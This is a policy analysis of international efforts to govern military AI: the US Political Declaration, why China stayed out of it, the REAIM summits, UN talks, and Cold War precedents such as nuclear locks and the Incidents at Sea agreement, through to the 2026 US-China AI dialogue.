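A military would adopt seven of the ten measures, C and E through J, for its own benefit, whether or not its enemy had signed the Declaration. For example, the army whose tank-hunting drone fails in snow would specify under H that the drone is for dry, open country. Under I, it would test the drone there and check it again after every retraining. Under G, it would teach crews that the drone is unreliable in snow, and under J, it would give them a way to call off an attack.

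In *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, Steene and Jenks (2023) explain that under Measure F, only a country's own defense staff need to be able to audit its systems, so the country doesn't have to open them to outsiders. Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons, helped develop the Declaration. They also explain that Measure J doesn't require a person to stop the system. Their example is a space rocket whose software detects a fault and destroys the rocket faster than a person could.

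The Declaration's measures cover more than weapons. Steene and Jenks note that "military AI capabilities" include decision-support systems and even software for payroll and promotions. The Declaration therefore applies to command software that Directive 3000.09 mostly leaves out.

Like the directive, the Declaration sets no thresholds, which is its main weakness. Six of the ten measures depend on the word "appropriate" or "appropriately". Steene and Jenks say testing should be more rigorous when a failure would do more harm, which is sensible, but each government decides how much testing is enough.

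### How the text changed in 2023

The State Department released a first draft on 16 February 2023. Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* reproduced its 12 practices, most of which survived in some form. The biggest change by November was the removal of a practice under which states would have kept humans in control of all actions critical to decisions about using nuclear weapons.

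The final text also omits the Pentagon's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". Measure E mentions only "appropriate care", though measure G still calls for training so that people can make informed judgments. The draft called for states to publish their principles for military AI, but the final text calls for them only to adopt principles and release whatever information they consider appropriate. The draft also called for designers to build in the ability to deactivate a misbehaving system, which the final text gives only as an example of a safeguard. The State Department also dropped a line about discussing how to apply the practices to exports.

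Some changes weakened the text, but the November version also added the warning about automation bias and the suggestion that states use AI to better protect civilians.

The shorter text had far more support than the February draft, which no other country had publicly signed, according to CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024). The shorter text had 32 endorsers by 1 November, and Wang reported in the South China Morning Post that it had 45 by the middle of the month. The changes to the text may have helped, but American diplomats had also had nine months to persuade other governments.

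Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) reported 54 endorsers of the declaration in March 2024, and the State Department's list had grown to 58 by late November. More than half were European. The others included Singapore, Libya and the Dominican Republic.

### The working groups, and the end of American leadership

On 19 and 20 March 2024, the State Department brought together 161 people from 60 countries near Washington to discuss how to put the declaration's measures into practice. Fourteen of the governments had not endorsed the text and attended as observers. Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024) describes three working groups that formed there.

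The United States and Bahrain led a group on assurance, which covered the technical measures of well-defined uses, testing and safeguards. Canada and Portugal led one on accountability, covering training, documentation and care by personnel. Austria led one on oversight, covering legal reviews, supervision by senior officials and unintended bias. The groups were to work for a year and gather ideas for a second conference.

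Madeline Mortelmans, then a senior Pentagon official, said the aim was to make the Declaration "not just a piece of paper". The Pentagon demonstrated its online toolkit for responsible AI, and an official said allies had welcomed its plans to share such tools openly. Endorsing states later presented their work at an event recorded in UN Web TV's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which advertised expert exchanges and help for less experienced countries. The groups are not known to have produced a common test standard or a way to check whether endorsers follow the measures.

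According to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, the process stopped when the US administration changed in 2025. The United States is not known to have formally withdrawn its endorsement. It still has its own rules on testing and senior review, but it has lost interest in getting other countries to adopt similar ones.

### China at three summits

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on military AI, called REAIM. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, China and the United States both joined a "call to action". *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), an article for the American Society of International Law, reports that 57 governments supported the call, including every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia, which the organizers had not invited.

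The call required very little of its supporters, who promised to continue a global dialogue and invited states to develop national policies on military AI. The United States released the first draft of its Declaration at the same summit. Perry World House's *UNIDIR AI Policies for Defense and Security* (2026) quotes the American aim of defining irresponsible behavior "in far more granular detail". China joined the call but not the American text, which no other state had joined at that point either.

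At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, more than 60 countries endorsed a 20-point "blueprint for action". The United States supported it, but China did not. Just Security reports that China objected mainly to language about keeping humans involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons.

The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Of the 85 countries that attended, 35 endorsed its "Pathways to Action" at the time. The United States and China declined. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) points out that this was the first of the three summit texts that neither supported. More countries joined later, and a list in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, names 45.

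The A Coruña text resembles the Declaration that Pentagon officials worked on. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reports that it calls for human responsibility for weapons, clear chains of command, robust testing and training, and sharing information about national oversight, but only "where consistent with national security". The official text also includes legal reviews, audit trails and ways to report incidents. RSIS notes that it leaves out the nuclear language China had opposed in Seoul.

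Dawn also reports a Dutch minister's remark that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma". That is too pessimistic about many of the measures, since an army that trains its crews to notice a drone's mistakes is no worse off if its rival doesn't. The comparison fits information sharing better, because a government that reveals how it oversees its weapons helps a rival that reveals nothing.

### Votes and talks at the United Nations

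The UN deals with military AI through several overlapping processes. The American position on them has changed sharply since 2024, while China has mostly avoided committing itself.

On 2 December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, for a resolution that created a forum for discussing autonomous weapons. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre, Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it and China abstained. The United States neither voted against it nor abstained. The center observes that many of the states that abstained have invested heavily in military AI. But Fiji and several countries near Russia, such as Estonia and Poland, also abstained, so an abstention is weak evidence about a government's motives.

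A year later, support had fallen slightly. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) reports a committee vote of 156 to 5 on a new resolution, with 8 abstentions. By the campaign's count, 163 states supported the next resolution, in October 2026.

The Netherlands and South Korea also took responsible military AI, the wider subject of their summit, to the General Assembly. The United States supported their first resolution in 2024, but in October 2025 it voted against the next, which arranged a three-day exchange of views in Geneva for June 2026. Explaining the vote, the Trump administration warned of "a global governance regime" that would put AI and American forces under central control. The informal meeting has no power to impose such control, but the administration said it was worried about what the meeting might lead to.

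Mexico introduced another resolution in 2025, on the risks of putting AI into the systems that command nuclear weapons. RSIS reports that every nuclear-armed state either opposed it or abstained. So neither the United States nor China supported it, though their leaders had agreed the year before to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control.

The most formal talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one can block a proposal. In September 2026 they agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). In November they met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate a treaty.

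A majority wanted a binding agreement by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces the proposal over the final two days. By Thursday evening, delegates had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate". On Friday the planned treaty became a "framework protocol", then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about 2 a.m. on Saturday the text still provided for negotiating "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m. both that phrase and "negotiate" were gone, after Russia reportedly objected.

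The members agreed to spend 2027 and 2028 trying to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". They will decide afterward whether it is binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* also lists Israel among the opponents. The Swiss chair called the result a "significant step forward", but the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that it included no clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

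These accounts don't name China among the countries that blocked the treaty mandate, but that doesn't mean China wanted one. Once Russia and the United States had made their opposition clear, China could let the proposal fail without saying how it would have voted.

### Explanations for China's absence

Chinese officials are not known to have explained in detail why China stayed out of the Declaration, but its other statements and choices offer some clues.

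China has presented its main proposals on autonomous weapons at the UN, and analysts whom Wang consulted in 2023 thought it preferred multilateral discussion to limits on its military options. The UN includes almost every country, while the United States wrote the Declaration and then invited others to join. But a preference for the UN can't explain all of China's choices, since it joined the Hague call, which was made outside the UN, and abstained on a UN resolution that did little more than arrange discussions. China may be most comfortable in the weapons convention, where it can block any proposal it dislikes.

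A more specific objection is that the United States wrote the declaration. Steene and Jenks trace the measure on bias to the Pentagon's AI principles and cite the reviews under Directive 3000.09 as an example of senior oversight. CNAS says the first draft essentially restated American policy. A Chinese official who endorsed the declaration would be accepting the Pentagon's way of working as the international standard, even if the PLA already worked that way. Yet China also declined to endorse the A Coruña text, after the United States had stepped back from the summits.

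Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that vague standards favor whichever country started first. A country that already has a directive, a testing guidebook and an online toolkit can present its own practice as the meaning of "appropriate", and the agenda of the 2024 meeting drew heavily on the Pentagon's approach. China didn't make this argument about the Declaration in its 2025 submission to the UN, which asked major powers not to seek "absolute military advantage" through AI. China's own standard of weapons "under human control" is no more precise than the Declaration's, and the only summit text China joined was the vaguest of the three.

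China's objection to nuclear language is the best-documented explanation for its refusal in Seoul. It can't explain the other two refusals, because the State Department had removed that language from the Declaration by November 2023 and the A Coruña text also omitted it. China also accepted similar language in its agreement with the United States later in 2024. It may have objected less to the principle than to accepting it in a text other countries had written.

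The last possibility is that China doesn't want outsiders asking about its practices. The Declaration commits endorsers to release some information, and the A Coruña text encourages them to share information about oversight. Both let governments keep almost anything secret, but a government that has publicly promised legal reviews and rigorous testing will still be asked whether it carries them out. The PLA is not known to have published rules for its own units, so it might have little to show.

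| Text | What supporters accept | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hague call, February 2023 | Further dialogue and an invitation to write national policies | Joined | Joined |
| Political Declaration, November 2023 | Ten measures and some public reporting | Wrote it | Stayed out |
| Seoul blueprint, September 2024 | 20 points, including human involvement in nuclear decisions | Joined | Declined |
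| US-China statement, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Joined | Joined |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2024 | A forum for discussion | Neither opposed nor abstained | Abstained |
| UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, 2025 | Urgent discussion of the risks | Opposed or abstained | Opposed or abstained |
| A Coruña text, February 2026 | 20 principles, including testing, audit trails and legal reviews | Declined | Declined |
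| Mandate on autonomous weapons, November 2026 | Two years of drafting, with the legal status left open | Accepted it after opposing a treaty mandate | Did not block it |

The record best supports the view that China avoids detailed commitments written by other countries. It accepted the Hague call, which contained almost no detail, and the nuclear statement, which it wrote jointly with the United States and required no reporting. It stayed out of all three texts that listed specific practices for armed forces. The record can't show whether China was avoiding scrutiny or limits on its weapons, because the detailed texts involved some of both. The cases are also few, and relations between China and the United States changed over the same period.

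### Agreement on content without a shared text

China's absence has little to do with disagreement over the measures. In 2024, Chinese and American experts agreed on 22 practices for testing military AI, several of which closely resemble measures G through J. In its 2025 submission, China proposed assessing and testing AI according to risk. CFR's *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* says the summit texts typically contain "common-sense commitments".

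The American refusal in A Coruña is even clearer evidence that governments can agree with a text and still not sign it. The United States had spent two years asking other countries to promise rigorous testing, trained operators and legal reviews. It then refused to sign a text that contained all three, while keeping similar rules for its own forces.

This is less surprising if most of the measures are self-interested. When signing adds so little to what an army already does, a country may decline because of a small loss of standing or a worry that a voluntary promise will lead to a binding one.

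China's absence from the Declaration matters mainly for measures that a military will take only if it expects its rival to do the same. Even for those measures, China's endorsement would have given American officials limited reassurance, because the Declaration provides no way to check whether the PLA tests its AI systems.

### Whether allied support made the text look like a bloc's

CNAS thought the main failing of the February 2023 draft was that the United States was "largely speaking alone". The endorsements that November were meant to fix this, but they may have made it harder for China to join a list that its rival had assembled. The list had 45 names by the middle of November, and Wang described many of the early endorsers as key American partners and allies.

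The same problem affected the A Coruña text, even without the United States. At least 28 of the 45 countries on Spain's list are American allies. Of these, 24 belong to NATO, and Australia, Japan, the Philippines and South Korea have their own defense treaties with the United States. Officials in Beijing could easily see the text as a Western position that the United States happened not to sign.

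The argument has limits. China joined the Hague summit's call to action even though two American allies, the Netherlands and South Korea, had organized the summit. Pakistan, a close partner of China, endorsed the A Coruña text. Many countries not allied with the United States also supported the Declaration, so Chinese officials could have presented an endorsement as joining an international majority.

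How countries joined may have mattered as much as which ones did. In The Hague, China and the United States joined the same call at the same time, and neither had to sign the other's document. For the Declaration, the United States first gathered support from its partners. CNAS later urged it to add more of its most important military allies, which would have given the Declaration more weight among countries that already work with the Pentagon but probably made it even less attractive to China.

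## Earlier safety measures shared between rivals

China and the United States already share one set of military safety rules, for encounters between their ships and aircraft. They wrote the rules together, so neither had to sign a text that its rival had first circulated among allies. The United States had earlier tried to reduce two dangers it shared with the Soviet Union, the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons and collisions between warships. The three cases differ in what each side wanted for its own reasons, what it shared and withheld, and what happened afterward.

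### Locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a coded lock inside a nuclear weapon that prevents anyone from arming it without the right code. Higher command holds the code, so the soldiers who guard the weapon can't set it off on their own. Later models also shut down after several wrong guesses. A six-digit code has a million possibilities, so a thief who gets ten guesses has one chance in 100,000 of finding the code.

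The United States developed the locks because it worried about its own weapons in Europe, some of which were held by allied forces. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, reports that officials feared an ally might seize a weapon or that someone might make "a psychotic attempt to fire one". The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who lead the American armed services, considered the weapons safe enough and argued that no device could improve both safety and readiness. President John F. Kennedy stopped sending weapons to the allies until plans for the locks were under way. In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), he ordered locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them.

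Kennedy ordered the locks without an agreement with Moscow. But Americans would also be safer if Soviet weapons had locks, since a Soviet officer who fired without orders would probably fire at the United States or its allies. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the locks in a speech at an arms control conference in Michigan, apparently hoping the Soviet Union would copy the idea. The United States kept the designs and codes secret.

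The Soviet Union later used coded locks too. Soviet leaders had their own reasons to fear disobedient officers, so it is unclear how much the American hint mattered. In 1971 each government promised the other to maintain and improve, "as it deems necessary", its safeguards against accidental or unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, but neither could check the other's locks.

### Why Washington did not help China and Pakistan

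Washington was more reluctant to share the lock technology itself. Officials told The New York Times in 2007 that the Clinton administration had decided against giving it to China for fear that it would improve Chinese warheads and reveal how American ones worked. The United States also considered sharing it with Pakistan, after Pakistan's nuclear tests in 1998 and again after the attacks of September 2001. Government lawyers objected that this would violate the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and American law, and Pakistani officials suspected that an American lock might contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons. The United States paid for other kinds of nuclear security in Pakistan instead. These accounts come largely from unnamed officials, so they are weaker evidence than Kennedy's declassified order.

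One argument against helping a rival with locks is that they make its arsenal more usable. A government that worries about theft may store its warheads in pieces, far from the front. If it trusts its locks, it can assemble the warheads and send them to more units. American history supports this argument, since Kennedy halted shipments to the allies until locks were on the way. The argument is weaker for a state whose weapons are already assembled and ready to fire, because locks then add safety without changing much else.

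Another argument against sharing safety technology is that it makes the recipient's arsenal more legitimate. Pakistan built its weapons outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and installing American technology in them would have suggested that the United States accepted them. This objection hardly applies to China, which the treaty recognizes as a nuclear-weapon state.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) treats the locks as a precedent for AI, because the United States may again have its own reasons to want a competitor to be safer. But it warns that technical help could also advance China's AI capabilities, and describes subjects such as risk management and incident reporting as safer to discuss.

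### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

During the 1960s American and Soviet crews often harassed each other at sea by flying low over each other's ships, bumping hulls and staging mock attacks. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber that had made several close passes over an American aircraft carrier crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its entire crew. Both navies wanted to keep watching each other without losing crews or starting a war by accident.

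The Soviet Union accepted an American proposal for talks in late 1970. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, negotiators met in Moscow in October 1971 and in Washington in May 1972. John Warner, the US secretary of the Navy, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, the commander of the Soviet navy, signed the agreement on 25 May, during President Richard Nixon's summit in Moscow.

*The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) describes the 1972 rules. Ships must stay far enough apart to avoid a collision, and a ship shadowing another must not endanger it. Crews must not simulate attacks, launch objects toward passing ships or shine lights at a ship's bridge. Pilots must approach ships with caution and must not perform aerobatics over them.

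The agreement also includes procedures for the two navies to talk. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they must give notice, usually three to five days ahead, of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft. The navies report incidents through the naval attachés at their embassies and meet every year to review how the agreement is working. At their first review they decided that civilian ships needed protection too, and in 1973 they extended the ban on mock attacks to cover them.

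Neither navy gave up a ship or stopped spying on the other. They set no minimum distance between ships, so captains still had to judge what was safe. They kept the details of their annual reviews private, which let officers discuss mistakes without embarrassing their governments.

### What happened after 1972

Incidents fell from 100 to 40 a year within two years, according to figures Pedrozo takes from Eric McVadon, a retired American admiral. In 1973 nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean during the Yom Kippur War, and Pedrozo partly credits the agreement for the absence of serious incidents. A book review published by Air University, the US Air Force's education center, also reports that incidents became rarer and less severe.

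The agreement can't be credited with the whole decline, because the two governments were also pursuing détente, a general easing of tensions, and might have told their crews to behave better anyway. *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions* (Redden and Saunders, 2012) lists détente as one of three reasons for the agreement, along with fear that an incident would escalate and the growing similarity of the two navies' surveillance. Détente could therefore have produced both the agreement and the decline.

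In April 1980, after détente had ended and a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of six violations in eight days around the USS Harlan County, an American ship watching Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. Two more incidents followed that month. The Naval Historical Foundation's *We are not hearing about any fiftieth anniversary IncSea celebrations* (2022) recounts that the American naval chief considered postponing the annual review in Moscow. The navies held it anyway, but cut the social events. The rules didn't stop every dangerous encounter, but the two navies kept meeting to discuss them even after relations had sharply declined.

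The Soviet navy had its own reason to protect this channel. The Soviet Union was traditionally a land power, and Pedrozo notes that the agreement gave its navy prestige and a relationship with its American counterpart that the Red Army lacked. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) also discusses why the Soviet navy valued the direct link. The reviews continued with Russia, with some breaks. The U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2018 Statement* (2018) records one in Moscow in July 2018.

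The agreement worked less well where the two governments disagreed about the law. It covered only the high seas, and in 1988 the United States sent two warships through waters off Crimea that the Soviet Union claimed. Soviet ships rammed both. The governments disagreed about whether the American ships had a legal right to be there, which a rule about safe distances couldn't settle.

Other countries evidently thought such agreements useful. The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists 12 NATO members, including the United States, that signed one with Moscow.

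### American and Chinese rules for encounters

In January 1998 the United States and China signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. UNCLOS Debate's *U.S. and China have established a bilateral forum to resolve differences* quotes its stated purpose as creating "a stable channel for consultations" between their naval and air forces. American negotiators kept "incidents at sea" out of the title because the phrase sounded too much like the Cold War. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the agreement borrowed the private annual consultations from the 1972 U.S.-Soviet agreement but left out the system of signals that ships had used. It also lacked the earlier agreement's detailed rules.

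Three years later, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane about 70 miles off Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane made an emergency landing on the island, where China held its crew for 11 days. The two militaries suspended contacts for more than a year.

In 2014, the navies of the United States, China and 19 other countries adopted more detailed rules, the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which covers communication and basic maneuvers. That November, the American and Chinese defense ministries adopted their own Rules of Behavior, and a year later they added an annex on encounters between aircraft. The Rules encourage crews to communicate, keep a safe distance and avoid reckless maneuvers or simulated attacks, according to the International Crisis Group's *Risky Competition* (2022).

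Neither set of rules is binding, and the two countries' own Rules leave a lot of room for disagreement. "Safe distance" depends on conditions such as visibility and traffic. The annex applies some procedures only "to the extent practicable when compatible with mission requirements", so a pilot whose mission is to drive a surveillance plane away could claim an exception. American and Chinese experts agree that the Rules don't apply in territorial seas, but their governments disagree about where in the South China Sea those are. It is therefore least clear whether the Rules apply near disputed islands, where American and Chinese warships often meet.

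Dangerous encounters continued. In 2023 the Pentagon counted nearly 300 risky or coercive Chinese intercepts of American, allied and partner aircraft over two years, according to an article on the website of the Air Force's 315th Airlift Wing. In one, a Chinese fighter crossed 100 yards in front of an American aircraft. The count is the Pentagon's own and includes other countries' aircraft, so it can't be compared directly with the 40 incidents a year after the 1972 agreement.

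Redden and Saunders concluded in 2012 that China sometimes chose not to follow existing rules because it wanted to make American surveillance harder and riskier. They argued that a lack of rules was not the main problem. The encounters since 2014 fit this explanation, because clearer rules don't help much when one side wants the other to feel unsafe.

### Unanswered calls and canceled meetings

The American and Chinese militaries have also had trouble keeping their communication channels open. In December 2020 they failed to hold a scheduled maritime meeting because they couldn't agree on the agenda. China suspended the talks in 2022 over American political contacts with Taiwan (South China Morning Post). The talks resumed in Honolulu in April 2024 (U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, 2024).

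When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the American defense secretary tried to call his Chinese counterpart, who declined. China said Washington had "failed to create a proper atmosphere" for talks, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum*. American officials had complained about unanswered calls before. Kurt Campbell, a senior adviser to President Joe Biden, said that hotlines tend to "ring endlessly in empty rooms," according to Pacific Forum.

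But the channels sometimes work. In the fall of 2020, China misread a series of American actions as possible preparations for an attack on its outposts in the South China Sea. American officials told China through defense channels that no attack was coming, which helped calm the situation.

Even when both sides answer the phone, they may not share the most important information. The International Crisis Group describes an unofficial exercise in which American and Chinese experts acted out a crisis after the PLA shot down an American surveillance plane. The organizers told only the Chinese team that the shootdown was an accident. The Chinese players assumed that the Americans already knew, so they didn't mention it until the Americans asked directly. By then, the Americans had taken the lack of detail as a sign that the Chinese team was hiding something.

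Relations have since improved enough for regular meetings. Reuters reported talks in April and November 2025, after months of tension over trade. At a meeting in Hawaii in May 2026, both sides agreed that communication helps frontline troops avoid misunderstandings, according to The Standard's *Chinese US militaries hold candid talks on air and maritime safety*. In Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, they reviewed how the 2014 Rules had worked over the past year and set an agenda for 2027, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2026).

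### Whether safety rules encourage provocation

China's main objection is that safety rules make it easier for American forces to patrol near its coast. Taipei Times (2023) reported that a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson called American surveillance "the cause of the security issues on the seas" after a close encounter between aircraft that year. A Chinese analyst told the International Crisis Group, "Don't come, and then it will be safe".

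Suppose American planes fly 100 patrols a year near China, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a collision. On average there will be one collision every 10 years. If new rules halve that chance, there will be one every 20 years. But if the United States then feels safe enough to fly 200 patrols a year, collisions will be as frequent as before, and China will face twice as much surveillance.

China has reason to think it would gain less from safety rules than the United States, which wants safer encounters partly so that its forces can operate more predictably. Chinese patrols near the United States are much rarer than American patrols near China. But there is no good evidence that safety rules have led to more American patrols. The United States increased its military activity under the first Trump administration to challenge what it saw as Chinese attempts to undermine the international order,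 a motive that didn't depend on the 2014 Rules.

China also takes a risk by keeping encounters dangerous, as the death of its pilot in 2001 showed. Redden and Saunders found that Chinese leaders considered the danger of escalation limited and manageable. If those leaders are right, the threat of a collision is a fairly low-risk way to discourage patrols, but a misjudgment could lead to a war they don't want.

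Some Americans have also seen safety rules as a concession. Pedrozo opposed a US-China version of the 1972 agreement partly because it would treat the Chinese navy as an equal, which could help that navy win a larger share of China's defense budget. Pedrozo pointed out that the United States had 11 aircraft carriers and China had none, but China now has carriers too. Pedrozo's other objections hold up better. An agreement between navies wouldn't have covered the fishing boats and civilian agencies behind much of the harassment, and the two countries still disagree about what foreign militaries may do within 200 nautical miles of a coast.

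China's objection may weaken as its forces operate farther from home. Doshi (2020) argues that this shift gives China and the United States more equal reasons to prevent accidents. A Chinese captain in the Indian Ocean benefits from predictable American behavior there, even if Beijing still wants American captains to feel uneasy near Hainan.

### What carries over to AI

The three cases offer different lessons for military AI because they differ in what a rival can see and what it could learn.

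| | Nuclear locks | Rules for ships and aircraft | Military AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could one side's accident harm the other? | Yes | Yes | Yes, especially when armed systems meet |
| Can a rival see whether the measure is in use? | No | Usually | It can see how a drone moves, but not how its owner tested it |
| Could sharing the measure improve the rival's weapons? | The idea hardly, the design possibly | Hardly | Often, if the measure makes the software more accurate |
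| Who can discuss it? | Weapons scientists and officials | Naval and air force officers | Officers, software testers and possibly company engineers |

Of the conditions behind earlier safety measures, mutual exposure to accidents applies best to military AI. If an American drone attacks a Chinese ship by mistake, both governments face a crisis, just as they would after a collision. But the exposure may be uneven. If most encounters happen near China, Beijing could object to rules for drones for the same reason it objects to rules for surveillance planes.

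Professional contact is also useful for AI. Just as naval officers could discuss a near miss as a problem of seamanship, software testers could discuss why a model gets worse after retraining. RAND concludes from the history of the nuclear locks that earlier contact between experts can be critical to later cooperation. At their summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. Lonergan (2026) points out in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that these steps have no enforcement or verification, and suggests judging them as confidence-building measures. Godek and Elmgren take the maritime talks as a model in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. The maritime record suggests that a political dispute could easily interrupt an AI channel too.

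Rules for ships work partly because crews can film a dangerous turn and officers can argue about the video at the next review. Proposed rules for autonomous vessels are hard to check when they cover things that can't be filmed, such as whether a software test was skipped.

In this respect, military AI is more like the nuclear locks. The United States couldn't see whether Soviet weapons had locks, but it didn't need to. Each side wanted locks for its own protection, so the United States could publicize the idea without getting anything in return. Publicizing an AI safety measure could also be enough if a military would adopt it whatever its rival did, but not if the military would adopt it only when it knew its rival had too.

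Safety is also harder to separate from performance in AI. A rule about keeping a safe distance doesn't improve a warship's aim, and a coded lock doesn't make a warhead more powerful. But teaching a drone to tell a snowplow from a tank makes it both less likely to kill the snowplow's driver and more likely to destroy the tank. American officials could tell the PLA that drones need testing in snow without sharing the training method that fixes the problem, much as McNaughton described the locks without revealing their design.

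## How the United States and China could cooperate without conceding

In 2024 the United States and China agreed that people should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2026 they added a dialogue on AI, a channel for reporting AI incidents and, according to the United States, an understanding that people should stay involved in major military action. Neither government gave up any weapons, but the terms are so loose that officials still have to work out what their militaries would do differently.

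### What the two governments announced in September

US treasury secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September 2026, a few days before Xi's state visit to Washington. American officials proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Lonergan quotes Bessent's aim of moving "from opaque to more transparency".

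By 26 September both governments had announced the dialogue and the incident channel. The American wording comes from the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and the Chinese wording from the State Council. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | They agreed on "the establishment of" it |
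| Name of the technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits" | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The texts are so similar that officials probably drafted them together. They differ mainly in what they call the technology. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and prefers "super intelligence". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said both leaders had agreed on the new term, but the Chinese text doesn't use it. Researchers usually use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people, so an American official who didn't want to report a drone accident could argue that the drone's simple recognition model wasn't super intelligence.

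### Whether the dialogue has met

American and Chinese teams discussed AI during their September trade talks, before the announcement, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry called this the first AI dialogue within the trade talks, 秦 reported in *中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). The Biden administration had held separate AI talks with China in Geneva in 2024.

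On 8 October a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson would not say when the US-China AI dialogue would meet and referred a reporter to the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. Bessent said on 10 November that Trump and Xi's coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before their release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but as of early December it is unclear whether officials also held a separate session.

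The incident channel may not be working yet either. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement specified who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

The two governments described the Shenzhen meeting differently. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) gives the Chinese account. The most detailed American account is a television interview that Bessent gave the next day. Reuters covered it in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent described the understanding in three ways.

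| Speaker | Wording | What it covers, if taken literally |
|---|---|---|
| Xi | The two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control" | All AI, civilian and military |
| Bessent | People should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" | Every decision, even a ship's gun shooting down a missile |
| Bessent | SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" | Major actions only |
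| Bessent | "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" | Only the launch of a major operation |

Xinhua reports that Xi called for human control, not that the leaders agreed on it, and doesn't mention military action. Trump made a broader claim, telling reporters that he and Xi had agreed to develop AI safety rules together, according to Sputnik's *特朗普表示与习近平主席就制定人工智能领域的共同安全措施达成一致* (2026). Beijing may therefore not think it has promised anything about its armed forces.

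Bessent argued that the understanding has "nothing to do with competition". That is true of his last version, since no government wants software to start a war by itself, but his first version, taken literally, would rule out automatic missile defenses.

The word "major" is undefined. Sinking one patrol boat with a drone is a small attack, but near a disputed shoal it could start a war. "Involved" is just as vague. If an officer sends 500 drones to attack a fleet and they choose their own targets for the next two hours, a person was involved only in the launch. The leaders also didn't announce any way to check what either military does. Udinmwen wrote on 28 November in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

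Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. They have agreed to prepare an action plan for the wider relationship, and it could include definitions. Officials could make the understanding more specific in several ways, some of which would reveal much less than others.

### Parallel statements and shared terms

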